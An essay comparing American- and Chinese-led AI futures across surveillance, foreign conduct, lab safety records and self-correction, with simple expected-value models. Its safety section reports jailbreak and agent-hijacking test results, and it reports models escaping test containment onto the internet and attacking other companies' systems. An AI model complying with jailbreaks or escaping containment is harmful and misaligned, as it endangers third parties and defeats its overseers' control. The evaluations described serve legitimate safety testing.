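Xinjiang is better evidence of the party's willingness to repress people than of what AI can do without human labor. The platform was closer to a large database with simple rules than to a modern AI model, and police officers spent long hours visiting homes and entering data. Anthropic expects frontier AI to make such repression cheaper and more pervasive, which seems likely, since a modern model could do most of the typing and reading. The economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues found in 2023 that Chinese local governments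 bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

The best evidence for the party is economic. Nearly 800 million Chinese people have escaped extreme poverty since about 1980, and life expectancy in China is now about the same as in the United States. One participant in *China Derangement Syndrome*, another LessWrong discussion, pointed out that the United States imprisons about five times as large a share of its people as China does. He later agreed that this was weaker evidence than he had thought. Official Chinese figures leave out people in Xinjiang's camps, and a government can repress people without locking them up.

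Some people expect China to share the wealth from AI more fairly, because the party can overrule billionaires. But a reply in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry and military strength. American inequality is a good reason to doubt that the United States would share the wealth either. The United States is far ahead on political freedom, though.

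### How each might treat everyone else

Anthropic says Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. In 2019 Steven Feldstein, then at the Carnegie Endowment, counted 63 countries using AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 using such technology from American companies. In another 2023 paper, Beraja and the same colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition, above all in years of unrest, and that American exports did not follow this pattern. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan officials read the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied the report.

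Companies in democracies have done similar business. The Israeli company NSO Group sold phone-hacking spyware to Saudi Arabia, among others, before the United States blacklisted it in 2021. The *New York Times* reported in 2020 that a surveillance computing center in Xinjiang ran on chips from Intel and Nvidia. Anthropic's claim still holds up fairly well, but buyers often already wanted these tools, and American leadership alone would not stop the trade.

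China's record with armed force is harder to interpret. *China Derangement Syndrome* distinguishes three fears that American writers often combine: that China would overthrow Western governments, that its wealth and prestige would lead other countries to copy its system, and that AI would make it impossible for the United States to overthrow China's government. The post calls the first fear unfounded, noting that China has one foreign military base, while the United States has more than 700, and that China has almost no history of backing coups abroad.

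Critics replied that the post ignored China's threat to Taiwan and its pressure on foreign companies over what they say about the island. One compared China to an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. The post acknowledges that a European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as a threat on similar grounds, shortly before the United States acquired an overseas empire. China's restraint is some evidence of how it would act with superior AI, but the evidence is weak.

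Both governments already use AI against foreigners. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says AI-assisted targeting played a prominent part in the American military campaign against Iran. Asked by reporters about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used it, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #80* cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have more than doubled their attacks with the help of AI. Given how both countries have behaved abroad, an outsider has much less reason to prefer the United States on this dimension than an American or a Chinese dissident has on the previous one.

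### Who is more careful?

Anthropic's most striking safety comparison is that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests and American models with 8%. The figures come from tests that CAISI published in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by its parent agency, NIST. The 94% was for DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, under a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. AI agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those based on American models to obey malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task.

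Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced these results as proof that "American AI dominates," so the government was not neutral. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but they are old. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, and newer Chinese models have done better.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public attacks meant to hijack it as an agent succeeded. But it never refused to build working attacks on software when CAISI didn't say that the purpose was malicious. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards, which may matter more than any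 of these scores.

Anthropic also says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. This figure measures openness more than safety, because a lab can test a model without publishing the results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

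The *AI Safety Index* is a newer and broader comparison. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including testing, safety research and whistleblower protection, using a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | Country | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | C |
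| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

The five American companies average about 1.8 on the index, and the three Chinese companies about 0.7. But xAI scored lower than two of the Chinese companies, and a company from France, a democracy, came last. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence. The index gives credit for publishing, which helps American companies, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey. The institute has no obvious reason to flatter American companies, since its co-founder Max Tegmark called the competition a suicide race.

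Chinese safety work is growing quickly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Chinese researchers published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, describe a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and efforts to stop Moonshot's Kimi from helping hackers. Concordia's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores, while those of DeepSeek and two other Chinese families rose sharply and then fell in some areas.

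The leading American companies are more careful by most of these measures, but they also build more dangerous models. Last Week in AI (2026) reports that in July and August 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot got onto the live internet during tests that should have contained them, and three of the four attacked other companies' systems. A company with a stronger model needs better safeguards to be as safe as a company with a weaker one.

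### Who would stop, and who could change course?

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong essay from June 2026, suggests that the Chinese Communist Party's obsession with power could make Chinese-led AI safer. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be a rival to the party, which already has people to deal with rivals. The essay also argues that China puts other goals ahead of speed. It has resisted buying Nvidia's H200 chips despite being behind in AI, and it has publicized court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States.

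Some of this evidence has other explanations. China may be refusing American chips to help its own chipmakers, which could make it a stronger competitor later. But the American record is not reassuring. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

Leaders can stop a dangerous project only if they hear about the danger. The LessWrong essay recognizes that a worried Chinese engineer would have to speak "up," to the party, because speaking "out" would risk punishment. Officials might then hide the warning to protect themselves, as Soviet officials did with known faults in the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An American engineer can go to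 a journalist or a member of Congress, but the US government can be secretive too. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reports that the White House developed a framework for testing frontier models in August but did not plan to publish the details.

China's leaders have sometimes changed course. They abandoned Mao Zedong's economic system, and they dropped their strict Covid controls in December 2022, soon after protests broke out. But they abandoned Mao's system only after he died, more than a decade after tens of millions of people had starved. Xi removed the presidential term limit in 2018. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argues that Americans would probably have a few elections in which to change direction before AI locked anything in, while Chinese citizens might have no such chance.

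The best reason to prefer American-led AI is that the United States can correct itself. As long as its democracy survives, it can fix its mistakes on the other dimensions too.

### Values that might last

Chinese rules require public AI systems to uphold "core socialist values," and Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes how political requirements are becoming part of the technical standards for AI. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models. But CAISI also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot may censor the model less in those languages because it has to compete for foreign customers, which a dominant China would not have to do.

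Scott Alexander, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten), doubts that we can predict much about life after superintelligence from today's repression. He argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler with superintelligence would have no reason to build camps because nobody could revolt.

Fear of revolt explains only part of what the Chinese Communist Party does. In 2021 it limited children to three hours of online video games a week and told broadcasters to keep "effeminate" men off the screen, though neither gamers nor boy bands threatened its rule. Secure rulers may also repress people because they believe it improves them. Even if a secure ruler did relax, his subjects, like the slaves of a gentle master, would have only as much freedom as he chose to allow.

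For people who care mainly about the very long term, the most important question may be which society is more likely to discover its own moral mistakes. Past majorities accepted slavery and denied women the vote, and today's majorities are probably wrong about something equally serious, perhaps the treatment of animals or of AI systems themselves. Critics of such mistakes need freedom to argue for unpopular views and organize around them. The United States offers much more of this freedom than China. So does Taiwan, which suggests that the obstacle in China is the Communist Party rather than Chinese culture. This argument favors open debate rather than current American values, so it would also count against an American president or company that used AI to make its own views permanent.

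### When either path could end either way

Either country's political system could change, which people often overlook when they compare a free American-led future with an authoritarian Chinese-led one. Suppose a free outcome is worth 0.8 and an authoritarian one 0.3. Suppose also that an American-led world has a 0.6 chance of staying free, about the same as a democracy's chance of surviving 50 years with a 1% yearly risk of breakdown, and that a Chinese-led world has a 0.25 chance of becoming free. The expected advantage of American leadership is then 0.175, compared with 0.5 if neither country could change.

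The American-led path is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, and the Chinese-led path is worth 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425. The gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.175. In general, the gap equals (p − q)(F − A), where p and q are the chances that the American-led and Chinese-led paths end in freedom, and F and A are the values of a free and an authoritarian outcome.

| Assumption changed | American-led | Chinese-led | Gap |
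|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.425 | 0.175 |
| American-led path stays free with probability 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.425 | 0.275 |
| American-led path stays free with probability 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| Chinese-led path becomes free with probability 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.275 |
| An authoritarian outcome is worth 0 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| An authoritarian outcome is worth 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

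Writers who favor an American lead mostly argue about how terrible an authoritarian future would be. That affects how much better one path is than the other. But as long as freedom is better than tyranny, which path is better depends only on whether the United States is more likely to stay free than China is to become free. If the two were equally likely, neither path would be better, however terrible tyranny was.

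The comparison also depends on the risk of losing control of AI. If losing control is worth 0 and has a 10% chance of happening under American leadership and a 20% chance under Chinese leadership, the gap grows slightly, to 0.20. American carelessness could reverse the ranking, but if the Chinese risk were 10%, the American risk would have to exceed about 36%.

A gap of 0.175 can still be very important. Across eight billion people, it is worth as much as giving 2.8 billion of them a free future instead of an authoritarian one, and lock-in could extend that to all their descendants. But it doesn't justify every risk the United States might take to win. If the United States raised its chance of leading from 70% to 80%, the expected value would rise by only 0.0175. An extra three percentage points of risk that everyone loses control would cancel nearly all of that gain.

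A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* notes that policymakers hardly ever choose between American and Chinese AGI. More often they choose whether China gets AGI 3 to 6 months or 6 to 12 months after the United States.

### A simulated race

One simulation compares racing China to build transformative AI with letting China build it alone, and with trying to persuade China to join an international consortium. It draws each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times and averages the results. It assigns extinction a value of 0, and uses guesses for the average values of the other outcomes and the chances of catastrophe.

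| Who builds transformative AI | Value if nothing goes wrong | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, in a race | 0.95 | 10% |
| China, in a race | 0.80 | 20% |
| China, without a race | 0.85 | 15% |
| An international consortium | 1.00 | 2% |

Racing scored slightly higher than leaving the field to China, with an average value of 0.754 against 0.722. Trying to form a consortium scored 0.748 with a 10% chance of success and 0.774 with a 20% chance, so it would beat racing at a chance of about 13%.

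Small changes can reverse the first result. If the chance of catastrophe after an American win were 17% instead of 10%, racing would be slightly worse than not racing. The simulation also leaves out war. On the other hand, it understates the American lead. It assumes China is about a year behind but draws the two countries' timelines independently, so the United States wins only a little more than half the races. With a more reliable lead, racing would look better, and the consortium would need a higher chance of success to be worth trying.

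The simulation's value for a Chinese victory is high, at 0.80, partly because it rests on a belief that every government would waste most of humanity's long-term potential. Someone who expected a Chinese-led world to be nearly worthless would get a very different result. The simulation is therefore more useful for finding out which guesses affect the result than for deciding what to do.

### Better for whom?

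Americans have the most to gain from American leadership because they can vote on who governs the dominant power. They would also be among the first to suffer if that government turned authoritarian, so they have the most reason to care about p.

A Uyghur in Xinjiang already lives with something close to the worst outcome. Suppose she values an American-led world at 0.7 if it is free and 0.4 if it is authoritarian, and a Chinese-led world at 0.8 if it becomes free and 0.05 if it stays authoritarian. With the same probabilities as before, the expected value for her is 0.58 on the American-led path and about 0.24 on the Chinese-led path, a gap almost twice that in the original example. But this assumes that American power would help her, which it might not do under Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference.

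Iranians could reasonably disagree about which country's lead would be better. In 2023, Iranian police announced that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves. A woman who fears those cameras has good reason to worry about autocrats buying better ones from China. A parent whose child died in an American strike that AI may have helped plan could reasonably fear American superiority. Either could also want neither country to dominate.

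For a Kenyan, the comparison may be close. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment writes that African developers choose between American and Chinese models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency. Suppose the teacher in Nairobi values a free world led by either country at only 0.6, because she has no vote in it, and an authoritarian American-led world at 0.3. She might value an authoritarian Chinese-led world at 0.4 if she expects China to leave Kenya mostly alone. The American-led path is then worth 0.48 to her and the Chinese-led path 0.45. If she valued the authoritarian Chinese-led world at 0.45 instead, she would slightly prefer Chinese leadership. She could hold that preference without being mistaken about Xinjiang, because it would rest on her guess about what each country would do to Kenya.

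### Shared leadership

If democracies shared control of the most powerful AI, so that no single government could misuse it, the main gain would be a better chance of staying free. Suppose sharing control raised that chance from 0.6 to 0.8 on the American-led path, and that path had a 70% chance of happening. The expected value for the world would then rise by 0.07. Making an American victory certain, without improving the chance of staying free afterward, would add only about 0.05, so in this example shared control is worth more than a guaranteed victory.

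Sharing leadership with China is riskier, because it would leave the Communist Party in power and each side might cheat. Suppose an arrangement in which neither country could dominate was worth 0.7 if it held, because most people would escape domination, and 0.3 if it collapsed. It would need more than a 75% chance of holding to be better than certain American leadership, worth 0.60. But American leadership isn't certain. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning a contest with China, the contest is worth about 0.55, so the arrangement would need only about a 62% chance of holding, and less if the contest might end in war.

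The four people would probably disagree about such an arrangement too. The Kenyan teacher might gain most, since her government could turn to one power when the other made unreasonable demands. The Uyghur might gain nothing unless the agreement protected people inside China, and the Communist Party would resist that more than almost any other term.

Such an agreement would also be easier to reach early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if governments work on them before the intelligence explosion. While neither country knows who will lead, each has a reason to want the loser treated fairly.
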